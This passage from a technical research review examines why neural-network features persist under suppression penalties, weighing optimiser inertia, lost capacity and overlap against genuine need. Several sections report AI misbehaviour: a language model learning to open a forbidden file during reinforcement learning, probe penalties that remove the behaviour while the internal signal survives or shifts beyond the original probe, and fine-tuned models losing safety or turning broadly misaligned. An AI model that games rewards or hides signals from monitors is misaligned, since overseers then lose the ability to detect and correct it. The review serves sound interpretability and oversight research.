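Raising the weight from 5 to 50 increased the lowest possible sum by 0.004 but the actual sum by 0.065. The correlation between gender and income therefore doesn't explain most of the actual increase. Poor training or off-target effects are more likely explanations. In Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data, the bound is zero, so it can't explain why sentiment accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points.

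### What erasure and suppression establish

Erasure and suppression differ, for example, when a network stores the answer twice, as (y, y), and its output uses the first copy. The table compares removing information from the finished network with training a network under the same restriction.

| What researchers remove | Finished network | Network trained under the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The first copy | Falls to chance | Can use the second copy at no cost |
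| Everything a linear probe can read | Falls to chance | Can keep its accuracy if it learns a non-linear encoding |
| All information about the answer | Falls to chance | Falls to chance |

Harm from erasing information is good evidence that a finished network uses it in the erased form, provided that new probes can't recover the information and random deletions do much less harm. Erasure can't show whether another network could have used a different form. Suppression tests that directly, but it doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

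In 2023, *LEACE* left open whether networks trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the property non-linearly. Fel and colleagues have since found such an encoding in DINOv2, as described earlier.

The two methods must agree only when all the information is gone, and researchers have no general way to remove all of it. *Shielded Representations* (2023) goes beyond linear probes by using a neural network's gradients to decide how to change each representation. But *LEACE* notes that erasure designed for one family of non-linear probes tends not to work against others. In the worst case, a network could store a property in a form that resembles encryption, and no practical probe could find it.

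## Is the resistance a product of the optimiser?

Gradient descent follows the local slope, so a feature can persist despite a penalty if every small step away from it raises the total loss, even when the network would perform equally well without it.

### A feature behind a barrier

Suppose a network uses a feature to a degree a, and its task loss is

L = a²(1 − a)².

The loss is zero at a = 1, where the network uses the feature fully, and also at a = 0, where it doesn't use the feature at all, so the feature isn't needed to reach zero loss. Between these two points, the loss rises to 1/16.

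Researchers start from a trained network with a = 1 and add the penalty λ|a|. For any λ above zero, the lowest possible total is now at a = 0. But for positive a, the slope of the total is

λ − 2a(1 − a)(2a − 1).

When a is between ½ and 1, the task loss pushes it back towards 1. This push is strongest at a ≈ 0.79, where it equals 1/(3√3), or about 0.192. If λ is smaller than that, gradient descent stops above 0.79, where the two forces balance. If λ is larger, a falls to zero.

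| λ | Final a | Final task loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.19, 81% of the feature persists and the task loss goes up, but removing the remaining 81% would lower the task loss by 0.023. Training has therefore not reached the global minimum, where removing what remains would have to add at least λR, about 0.15, to the task loss. A researcher who saw only the persistence and the higher task loss would seem to have good evidence that the feature is needed.

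The earlier check for failed runs doesn't catch this one, because it detects only runs that end with a higher total than the ordinary network. Here the task loss has risen by 0.023, which is less than λ times the fall in the feature (0.035), so the total is lower than the ordinary network's even though the run has missed a much better solution.

A penalty above the threshold can still fail if it is applied too briefly. At λ = 0.2 the slope is almost zero near a = 0.79, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a takes about 170 steps to fall to 0.5, compared with about six at λ = 1. A researcher who stopped the λ = 0.2 run at step 100 would find a at 0.77, and if they then removed the penalty, a would climb back to 1. With a learning rate ten times smaller, these changes would take ten times as many steps.

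### Is there a way round?

There is no way around the barrier when only one number can be adjusted, but there may be in a real network, which has millions of weights. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) marked CIFAR10 photographs with a small box whose position indicated the class. They compared a classifier that relied on the box with one trained on photographs without it. The loss rose to a barrier along the straight line between the two sets of weights, but they also found a simple curved path along which the loss stayed low.

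Ordinary fine-tuning often failed to move a classifier from one solution to the other. The table shows accuracy for classifiers trained on images of which 80% contained the box, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without it. The last column shows accuracy when the box stays in place but the photograph behind it changes. A classifier that ignores the box should score about 10% on this test.

| Fine-tuning | No box | Box in a random position | Box kept, photograph changed |
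|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 69.9% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Medium learning rate | 71.3% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| With two extra loss terms | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

One of the extra terms pushed the new weights towards values where a straight line back to the old weights would pass through high loss. The other made the network represent images with and without a box more alike. Together they removed the network's reliance on the box, and accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as with plain fine-tuning. So the box detector had persisted even though it wasn't load-bearing for recognising the photographs.

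When images contain no box, the task loss puts almost no pressure on the classifier to remove a box detector, so the resistance probably reflects this lack of pressure as much as a barrier. In a separate experiment, a large learning rate did change what the classifier relied on. Lubana and colleagues warn that such rates are also likely to distort useful features from the original training. If that happens, a researcher could mistake the damage for harm caused by suppressing a feature.

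### Weights that the penalty can't change

Sometimes the penalty can't affect the feature at all. If the penalty is computed from activations at layer 10 and researchers train only the later layers, its gradient is exactly zero, because changes to later layers can't alter the activations at layer 10. The feature will then persist at any penalty weight λ.

Low-rank updates cause a subtler problem. To save memory, researchers often leave a weight matrix W as it is and train a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, which can have rank r at most. Suppose W writes a property along k independent directions, the columns of V. To cancel all of them, the correction must satisfy

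VᵀBA = −VᵀW.

If the right-hand side has rank k, then r must be at least k. A correction of rank 8 therefore can't stop W from writing a property along 20 independent directions. The property could look resistant even though training all the weights would remove it easily.

Deleting a direction while training continues can also preserve the feature at its source. In the simplified model of Fel and colleagues, the output is wᵀPWx, where W is the encoder and P is a projection that deletes the directions A that held the unwanted feature. Every gradient that reaches W has passed through P, so it has no component along A, and the old encoding does not change. Researchers who measured the activations before the projection would find that the feature had persisted perfectly, but only because no gradient was acting on its encoding.

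### A penalty given as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers can penalise an internal property by subtracting a probe's reading from the score. Training then favours responses with low probe readings, whereas a penalty in the loss would act directly on the activations the probe reads.

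Let π(τ) be the probability that the model gives response τ, and z(τ) the strength of the property in its activations for that response. The expected penalty is

Ω = Σ π(τ) z(τ).

Both π and z depend on the weights. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the product rule gives

∇Ω = E[z∇log π] + E[∇z].

The term with ∇log π makes responses with a high z less likely. The term with ∇z lowers z within the responses themselves. The basic policy-gradient formula, which *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) traces to Williams in 1992, doesn't differentiate the reward, so a penalty given only as a reward lacks the ∇z term.

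The consequence is clearest when the property is equally strong in every response, so that z is a constant k. Then

E[k∇log π] = kΣ∇π = k∇(Σπ) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. However large λ is, there is no pressure on the property at all. When z does vary, the model can reduce the penalty by choosing different responses. Its activations may change as a result, since, as *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) shows, a reward does have a gradient with respect to hidden activations. But that gradient acts only through their effect on the model's choices.

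Fel and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that had to solve number puzzles and was told not to open a file containing the target number. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. They then added penalties based on an internal signal of forbidden file access, all of which nearly eliminated the behaviour. The table shows how well probes could still detect the forbidden action after 150 updates. The original probe's accuracy was 0.98 before training.

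| Penalty | Original probe | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiated through the activations | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Given only as a reward | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

With a reward-only penalty, the signal remained readable after the behaviour had disappeared. The penalty had never acted on the signal directly, so this isn't evidence that the model needs it. Under the differentiated penalty, the original probe failed but a new linear probe worked almost perfectly, so the failure isn't evidence that the signal had been removed.

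In another experiment, they trained Mistral-7B to avoid harmful answers with a loss that acted only through the probabilities of its output. Adding a penalty differentiated through the activations reduced the original probe's AUC from 0.82 to 0.67. This supports the explanation that the ∇z term makes the difference, although they used only one seed.

The separation is complete when the score comes from another model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false statements, using rewards from probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The trained weights can't affect the frozen copy's activations for a given response, so ∇z is zero. The trained model's own features can therefore survive this training without resisting anything. Prasad and colleagues relied on this survival when they ran the same probes on the trained model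 to select its best answers.

### Does it matter when the penalty starts?

In the barrier example, a penalty of 0.1 fails to suppress the feature if the network starts at a = 1 but succeeds from any start below about 0.6. Applying a penalty before the network has settled on a feature can therefore make suppression easier, though in real networks an early penalty can also do more harm than a later one.

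Ranadive and colleagues applied the class-selectivity penalty only to the early and middle layers of ResNet50, an image classifier, at a strength of 20. In ordinary training, selectivity in these layers rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and fell over the next few. Applying the penalty from the start prevented this peak, and accuracy remained low for as long as the penalty stayed on. Accuracy was almost normal when the penalty began at epoch 5, or even after a single epoch. At a strength of 1, the timing hardly affected accuracy.

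They conclude that selectivity in the early epochs is critical to successful training. But in another run, they lifted the penalty after four epochs, and the network recovered by epoch 20. It had missed the usual peak in selectivity without lasting harm, although selectivity may have risen later. So a network may need some selectivity early in learning, but not necessarily in the first four epochs.

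The early-start and late-start networks finished under the same penalty. If both ended with similarly little selectivity, the late-start network shows that a network can have that little and still be nearly as accurate as normal. The early-start network's additional loss of accuracy would then come from the path its training took. The effect of the grammatical-attention penalty on BERT also depended on timing, but there the harm came from lifting the penalty at the wrong moment.

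A component can also make learning more reliable without improving the result. Keskin (2026), in *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, trained small networks of units that communicate in pulses, as brain cells do. With 40 extra units linking the input directly to the output, 49 of 50 networks learned the task, compared with 35 of 50 without them. The successful networks were about equally accurate with or without the extra units (99.0% and 98.6%).

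Removing the extra units partway through training sometimes reduced accuracy more than training without them from the start. One network reached 99.5% accuracy when it never had the units, but only 53% when it lost them at epoch 5. Keskin attributes this to co-adaptation, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Two of 13 networks failed when they lost the units at epoch 5. None of the 13 failed when trained without the units from the start, a result with about a 1% chance if the failure rate were the 30% found in the main experiment.

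### Old behaviour in fine-tuned language models

Language models usually go through a long pretraining on general text and a much shorter fine-tuning. If fine-tuning fails to remove a feature, this difference in length may be the reason.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and trained each version on the answers of another. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when they trained a later version on an earlier one's answers than when they trained the earlier version on the later one's. The gaps ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. Ji and colleagues interpret this as resistance to moving away from pretraining. But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier versions may simply have written more predictable text.

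In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues explain this by arguing that a small new dataset disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset far more than what it learned from a huge one.

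On that explanation, old behaviour comes back because so much training supports it, and no capability has to depend on it. Ji and colleagues also brought the old behaviour back by training the models on it, a much stronger intervention than lifting a penalty. They used models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters from 2024 or earlier, but newer work supports the same conclusion.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, ran a fine-tuned model and its predecessor on the same text. At one intermediate layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with its predecessor's, then ran the remaining fine-tuned layers on the result. Across 13 pairs of models, the output tended to revert to the predecessor's behaviour and usually stayed fluent. Random noise of the same size didn't have this effect in the cases they checked. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice had made one model misbehave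 more broadly, and the swap reduced its misaligned answers from 35.6% to 13.5%.

Fine-tuning doesn't directly train the later layers to keep handling the old activations. Sharma and Trivedi call the surviving ability representational inertia. They caution that it doesn't show where fine-tuning changed the model, because the later layers may also have changed but be unable to overcome the old activations.

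One of their experiments suggests that a model can lose some of this inertia without losing general knowledge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests even after such a swap, and its refusal rate under the swap rose from 54.8% to 95.4%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, went from 67.4% to 68.4%. However, it answered fewer harmless questions that looked harmful (77.1%, down from 87.6%).

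Features can also stay the same because training doesn't concern them. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. They inserted errors into the model's working and trained probes to detect them. The model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the probes' AUC for one type of error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range within the margin of error.

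The same method distinguished early from late checkpoints at the final answer with an AUC of 0.93, so it could detect change. But the training rewarded correct answers and did not penalise the error signal, so there was no optimisation pressure for the signal to resist.

### Do long-lived features matter more?

A feature that lasts through most of training might do so because the model depends on it. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two Pythia language models. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once, and matched the features across seven checkpoints. About 50 broad features in each model were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the first.

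They then ablated whole groups of features together. The table shows the rise in the model's loss, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Long-lived features | Similar features that were less stable |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |

Long-lived features seem to carry more of the load in finished models. The difference is clear in the larger model, but the intervals overlap in the smaller one, and ablating features one at a time didn't reveal it in either.

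The model's reliance on the long-lived features doesn't show that it had to have them. Later parts of the network have more time to adapt to features that appear early, so the model may rely on these features partly because they persisted. Around a third of them were weakly active before training, which suggests that the random starting weights partly determine which features become load-bearing. Penalising the long-lived features from the start of training might lead the model to replace many of them with little loss of performance, but Stecher and colleagues didn't try this.

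ResNet50 is a counterexample to any general rule that a feature which persists through training is load-bearing. Some class selectivity remained in its early and middle layers until the end of training. But when Ranadive and colleagues ablated the most selective units in those layers after training, accuracy fell less than when they ablated random units. They describe this selectivity as a vestige of early training.

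### Testing for inertia

Four tests can help show whether resistance comes from inertia or from need. The table compares their results in the barrier example, where nothing needs *a*, and in the earlier two-route network with no substitute for *a*.

| Test | Barrier example | Two-route network, no substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch with λ = 0.1 | a ends at 0 from any start between 0 and about 0.6 | a ends at 0.91 from every start |
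| Raise λ and train for longer | a suddenly falls to 0, and the task loss returns to 0 | a falls smoothly, and the task loss rises towards 0.5 |
| Start without the feature, with λ = 0.1 | a stays at 0 | a rises to 0.91 |
| Suppress a fully, then lift the penalty | a stays at 0 | a returns to 1 |

The most direct test is to train a network that starts without the feature. If it ends with a lower total of task loss and penalty than the network that started with the feature, the network that started with it was stuck. In the barrier example at λ = 0.1, the total is 0 when training starts without the feature and 0.097 when it starts with it. A feature-free starting network can be hard to find. Lubana and colleagues could make one by leaving out the box, but nobody can strip a language model's training data of every sentence that rewards grammatical attention.

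Sweeping λ is easier, but a sudden disappearance isn't enough to diagnose inertia. In the earlier example from Ramirez and colleagues, the best solution also switched abruptly from full strength to none, and the task loss rose to 1. Researchers therefore need to check the task loss after the feature is gone.

A feature's return after the penalty ends can also be misleading. In the two-route network, *a* comes back even when there is an excellent substitute, because using *a* still lowers the loss by 0.005. The regrowth of induction heads after resets was ambiguous in the same way. The speed of the return is more informative. If each step again moves the weights by a tenth of the slope, *a* takes about 1,400 steps to get halfway back with the excellent substitute, but only seven without a substitute.

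A feature that doesn't return may still be useful. The network may be stuck at a higher task loss without it, so the comparison with an ordinary network still matters.

Training from scratch avoids a finished network's resistance to change, but Ranadive and colleagues' results show that an early, strong penalty can itself reduce performance. It's therefore worth trying several starting times and strengths. Among runs that suppress the feature equally well, the one with the smallest drop in performance gives the best estimate of how much performance must be lost to suppress it, because the larger drops in the other runs were avoidable.

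## Is the cost a loss of capacity rather than of the feature?

Even the smallest drop in performance that researchers can achieve may have little to do with the feature they suppressed, because a penalty can hurt a network that doesn't use the feature at all. The penalty may take up dimensions or weights that the network would have used for something else, or weaken useful features that overlap with the target. If λ is large, it may also dominate the training steps so much that the network learns the task badly.

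### More features than dimensions

Language models seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share them by pointing 120° apart. The features then interfere with each other, because the cosine between any two is −0.5. A later layer that reads one feature also picks up half of each of the others, with the sign reversed.

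In m dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/m, so features interfere less in wider networks. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks to compress thousands of features into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the networks represented nearly all the features at once, the loss usually fell in proportion to 1/m. Four families of open language models showed a similar pattern, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 instead of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that this match doesn't show why loss falls with width throughout a real network.

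If the toy result holds, we can estimate the cost of lost space alone. Let A/m be the part of the loss that depends on width. A penalty that puts k dimensions out of use raises it by

A/(m − k) − A/m ≈ kA/m².

Losing 16 dimensions would raise this part of the loss by a third in a network with 64 dimensions, but by only 0.5% in one with 3,072. If the number of lost dimensions stays fixed, doubling the width cuts the absolute increase in loss to about a quarter. When Liu and colleagues discouraged superposition, their networks kept the most frequent features and dropped the rest, so a shortage of dimensions could harm rare capabilities first.

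### Damage to overlapping features

Suppose researchers remove a direction u, and a useful feature lies along f. Both have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6. What remains of the useful feature is f′ = f − 0.6u, and

‖f′‖² = 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

The feature has lost 36% of its squared length, so a later layer that reads along f now receives a signal 0.64 times as strong. Retraining could restore the signal by multiplying it by about 1.56, although this would also amplify any interference. A layer that had learned to read perpendicular to u loses none of its signal.

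*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a related result for linear classifiers. Two edits can delete the same directions but distort the remaining activations differently. A classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either edit, whereas a frozen classifier will usually make different ones. Retraining therefore repairs harm from distortion, but it can't recover information that was only in the deleted directions. For example, directions that reveal someone's gender may also help to predict their profession.

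Unrelated features rarely overlap by as much as 0.6. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical cosine between random directions is about 0.02, so deleting one direction removes about 0.03% of the other's squared length. Related concepts are a much bigger problem. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested several methods for erasing "cat" from an image generator. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested subject in pictures made after erasure with three of those methods.

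| Subject | Original | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Tiger | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Lynx | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Panther | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| House | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The generator could still draw houses after every method, so it had not become worse at drawing in general. The method that removed "cat" most thoroughly also did the most damage to other cats, but thoroughness doesn't fully explain the damage, since ESD removed more of "cat" than UCE did and harmed tigers and lynxes less. These scores don't measure the cosines between features, so the animals may share features such as fur and whiskers rather than have separate features that overlap.

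Researchers can reduce this kind of damage by choosing the direction more carefully. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) points out that deleting a concept's raw direction assumes the direction contains nothing else. Its method adjusts the direction using activations for concepts that should survive. This changed those concepts less, but erasure was slightly weaker in some cases. If a similar adjustment to a suppression penalty removed most of the damage while the target stayed suppressed, overlap with other concepts would be the likely cause.

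### Sixteen reserved dimensions

A network that is short of space might also keep fewer spare copies of its features. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, discussed earlier, is relevant here because the model's duplicate encodings faded. The researchers reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, for five features: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. They first wrote the correct labels into those dimensions at every layer, so that the model could learn to use them. They then stopped supplying the labels and added a loss term that trained the model to write them itself.

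Afterwards, they trained linear probes on the other 3,056 dimensions at layer 10 and compared them with probes on the original model. Accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points for programming, 18.1 for cats and about 10 for each of the other three. It fell by only 1.6 points for finance, a control topic with no reserved dimensions.

If the researchers are right that the model dropped its duplicate copies to save space, training can create a network's need for a feature in one location. Forcing the reserved values on or off changed what the trained model wrote about, yet the original model worked without any such labels. Redundancy would also depend on spare capacity. The same feature might have several backups in a wide network and none in a narrow one, so ablating one copy would make the feature look load-bearing only in the narrow network.

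The experiment shows that the features moved, but it is a weak test of why they moved. The researchers didn't vary the model's width, which would be the obvious way to test an explanation based on space. They also supplied correct labels at first, which removed much of the training pressure to compute the features elsewhere. Unused encodings might fade during further training even if the model had plenty of room for them.

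The comparison with the original model is also a problem, because the training texts were built around the five features, not finance. Fine-tuning on them might have changed the encodings of those features more than the encoding of finance even if no dimensions had been reserved. A model fine-tuned on the same texts without reserved dimensions would have been a better baseline.

The researchers also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text as they reserved more dimensions. It rose from 11.04 in the original model to 11.16 with 16 reserved dimensions, 12.04 with 64 and 12.22 with 128. They see this as confirmation that space is valuable. However, going from 16 to 64 added 0.88, while going from 64 to 128 added only 0.18, which is odd if each dimension is worth about the same.

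The rise in loss at 64 dimensions is also larger than the toy formula allows. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, rose by 3.6%, but losing 64 of 3,072 dimensions should add at most 2.1%, even if limited width caused all of the loss. The extra increase could come from the fine-tuning, the added loss term or the difficulty of clearing dimensions that a finished model was already using.

Other evidence that redundancy depends on spare capacity is weak. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) compared small classifiers that distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s. With part of the image blacked out, a network of size 64 scored 0.862 and one of size 24 scored 0.847. The researchers think the larger network used its spare capacity for redundant representations, but the difference is small and robustness is only an indirect sign of redundancy.

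### When the penalty crowds out the task

Let g be the gradient of the task loss and r the gradient of the penalised property R. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the task loss by about

−η(‖g‖² + λ g·r).

If the gradients conflict, g·r is negative, and the step raises the task loss whenever λ is larger than ‖g‖²/|g·r|. For example, if both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5, any λ above 2 raises the task loss. Any λ below 0.5 is too small to reduce R, so the task loss and R both fall only when λ is between 0.5 and 2. *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (2026) derives the same kind of range for conflicting gradients in general.

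The task and penalty gradients can conflict even when training goes well. At a smooth minimum of L + λR, the task gradient g and the penalty gradient r satisfy g = −λr, so they point in exactly opposite directions, and the higher task loss there is the genuine trade-off between the two objectives. Conflict becomes a problem when the penalty dominates while the network still has most of the task to learn.

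A large penalty can slow learning even if the gradients don't conflict, because researchers often cap the length of each training step. If the task gradient g and the penalty gradient r are perpendicular and equally long, the task component of a capped step is 1/√(1 + λ²) of the step's length, or about a tenth at a penalty weight of λ = 10. The network then learns the task at about a tenth of the usual speed, so stopping too early would again exaggerate the suppression cost.

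Mixture-of-experts models are a practical example. They send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, called experts, and researchers usually add a penalty for using the experts unevenly. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) tested different penalty strengths and found that a strength of 1 gave the worst prediction loss, while 0.001 balanced the experts well enough without interfering much.

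*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes a way to balance experts without a penalty. The method adjusts each expert's chance of selection after every batch and adds no gradient. If both methods produced equally balanced experts but the penalised model predicted text less well, the cause would be the penalty's gradient rather than the balance. A similar comparison would be useful for suppression, but few internal features are this easy to control directly.

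Another option is to delete only the part of the penalty's gradient that opposes the task. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026), an extra loss that guided a robot's attention made training unstable, and this change fixed that. But gradient conflict isn't always the cause of the problem. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) reports that removing it completely from a multimodal model changed the combined score by only −0.002, far less than the spread of 0.037 between random seeds. The conflict in that model was very weak to begin with.

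### Does the cost shrink in larger networks?

If penalising a feature reduces performance because the network loses capacity, the reduction should be smaller in larger networks. The closest measurements from 2025 and 2026 are of broader constraints than a penalty on one feature, and their results conflict.

Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code with almost all weights set to zero. Making the weights sparser gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. When they widened a model and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, both the circuits and the predictions improved, which suggests that extra width makes sparsity less harmful to prediction. But they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes this as a challenge.

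In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained language models over a much wider range of compute, spanning three orders of magnitude. They compared models with and without a module that routes predictions mainly through named concepts, and describe the module's penalty as a small, fixed offset. The offset is in the scaling exponents, so the gap in loss changes with compute. In ordinary left-to-right models, loss scaled as compute to the power −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. Each thousandfold increase in compute therefore lowered the loss with the module by about 7% relative to the loss without it.

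Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to the fixed size of their concept library. The module makes up about 89% of all parameters at the 10-million scale and 4% at 8 billion, so the smallest models have the least capacity left for everything else. This fits the capacity explanation well, although the module adds structure rather than suppressing it.

An actual penalty gives less information about model size. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) penalised the number of attention links between tokens in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, while holding the loss near a chosen target. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, kept 0.22% of its links with a target loss 0.02 above its original loss. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% with a target 0.04 above its original loss. However, OLMo-7B's passages were eight times as long and the researchers trained only a low-rank correction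 to its weights, so the difference doesn't show that the larger model needed more links.

More capacity didn't help in a network that reads glucose sensors. In *GlucoPRISM*, Dukre, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) added losses that encouraged parts of the network's representation to stay the same when the day or the sensor changed. The table shows the AUC, in per cent, for predictions from that representation.

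| Extra losses | Standard network | Network five times larger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.85 | 65.17 |
| Full strength during training | 60.57 | 57.94 |
| Fitted afterwards, network frozen | 65.53 | 65.78 |

The larger network was no better without the extra losses, so capacity was probably not what limited performance. Dukre and colleagues think competing objectives are a plausible cause, and the network got worse at its original training objective as the extra losses fell, but they didn't measure whether the gradients conflicted. The cost was about two points higher in the larger network, a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors, judging by the reported t-values. This is good evidence that the cost didn't disappear with size, but not that it grew.

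The amount of data can confound such comparisons, because a penalty may also prevent overfitting. In *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026), a strong invariance penalty improved the rank score by 6.59 with 150 training examples and worsened it by 0.38 with 1,200. *Beyond topography* (2025) reports a similar reversal with penalty strength. A weak penalty on how an image classifier arranges its units improved accuracy, and stronger ones reduced it. A researcher who gives larger networks more data can't tell whether the size or the data changed the cost.

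### Decoys, width and a second capability

The most useful control would be to penalise a decoy, a property the network represents but doesn't need, such as the stray letter c. The decoy should match the target in rank (how many independent directions it occupies), in variance (how much of the activations' variation lies along those directions) and in the size of the penalty's gradient. If suppressing depth in a bracket network raised the loss by 0.10 and suppressing a matched decoy raised it by 0.08, only 0.02 could be attributed to depth specifically.

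Random directions, the usual control for erasure, are less suitable here because a network in training can avoid them without losing information. It is also better not to match the angle between the penalty's gradient and the task's. A penalty on a feature the task needs will oppose the task, so matching the angle could hide the effect researchers are looking for.

Another control is to train networks of several widths on the same data and measure one capability that the feature should serve and one that it shouldn't. Each explanation predicts a different combination of results.

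| Explanation | Matched decoy | Wider network, same data | Capabilities that suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability needs the feature | Costs much less than the target | Cost remains, unless the extra room allows a substitute | Mainly the one the feature serves |
| Lost space | Costs about as much | Cost falls, to about a quarter per doubling in the toy formula | Many, perhaps rare ones first |
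| Overlap | Costs less if it has fewer close relatives | Cost falls for chance overlaps, but may remain for related concepts | Those that use related features |
| Penalty crowds out the task | Costs about as much | No clear reason to fall | Most of them, though longer training may help |

A cost that shrinks with width is therefore ambiguous, since a wider network may have learned a substitute for the feature or may be less affected by losing the same number of dimensions. If the cost reflects only lost capacity, the target's and decoy's costs should shrink together. If the target's cost starts out much higher and falls towards the decoy's, a substitute is more likely.

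Overlap is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a decoy can match the target's rank and variance and still have fewer closely related features. Researchers need to test those related features directly, as with tigers and houses. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes close to this design for erasure in BERT. It compared erasing concepts such as negation with random erasure of equal energy, then used five tasks to check whether the damage was specific. Eight of 11 checks succeeded. One failure was on a task where BERT started at 96.3%, which the researchers considered too easy to reveal damage. The two capabilities being compared should therefore also be about equally difficult.

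Chen and colleagues' experiment on grammatical attention included one of these controls. The lasting damage was greater for grammar than for general language tasks, which counts against a general shortage of capacity. However, the experiment had no matched decoy.
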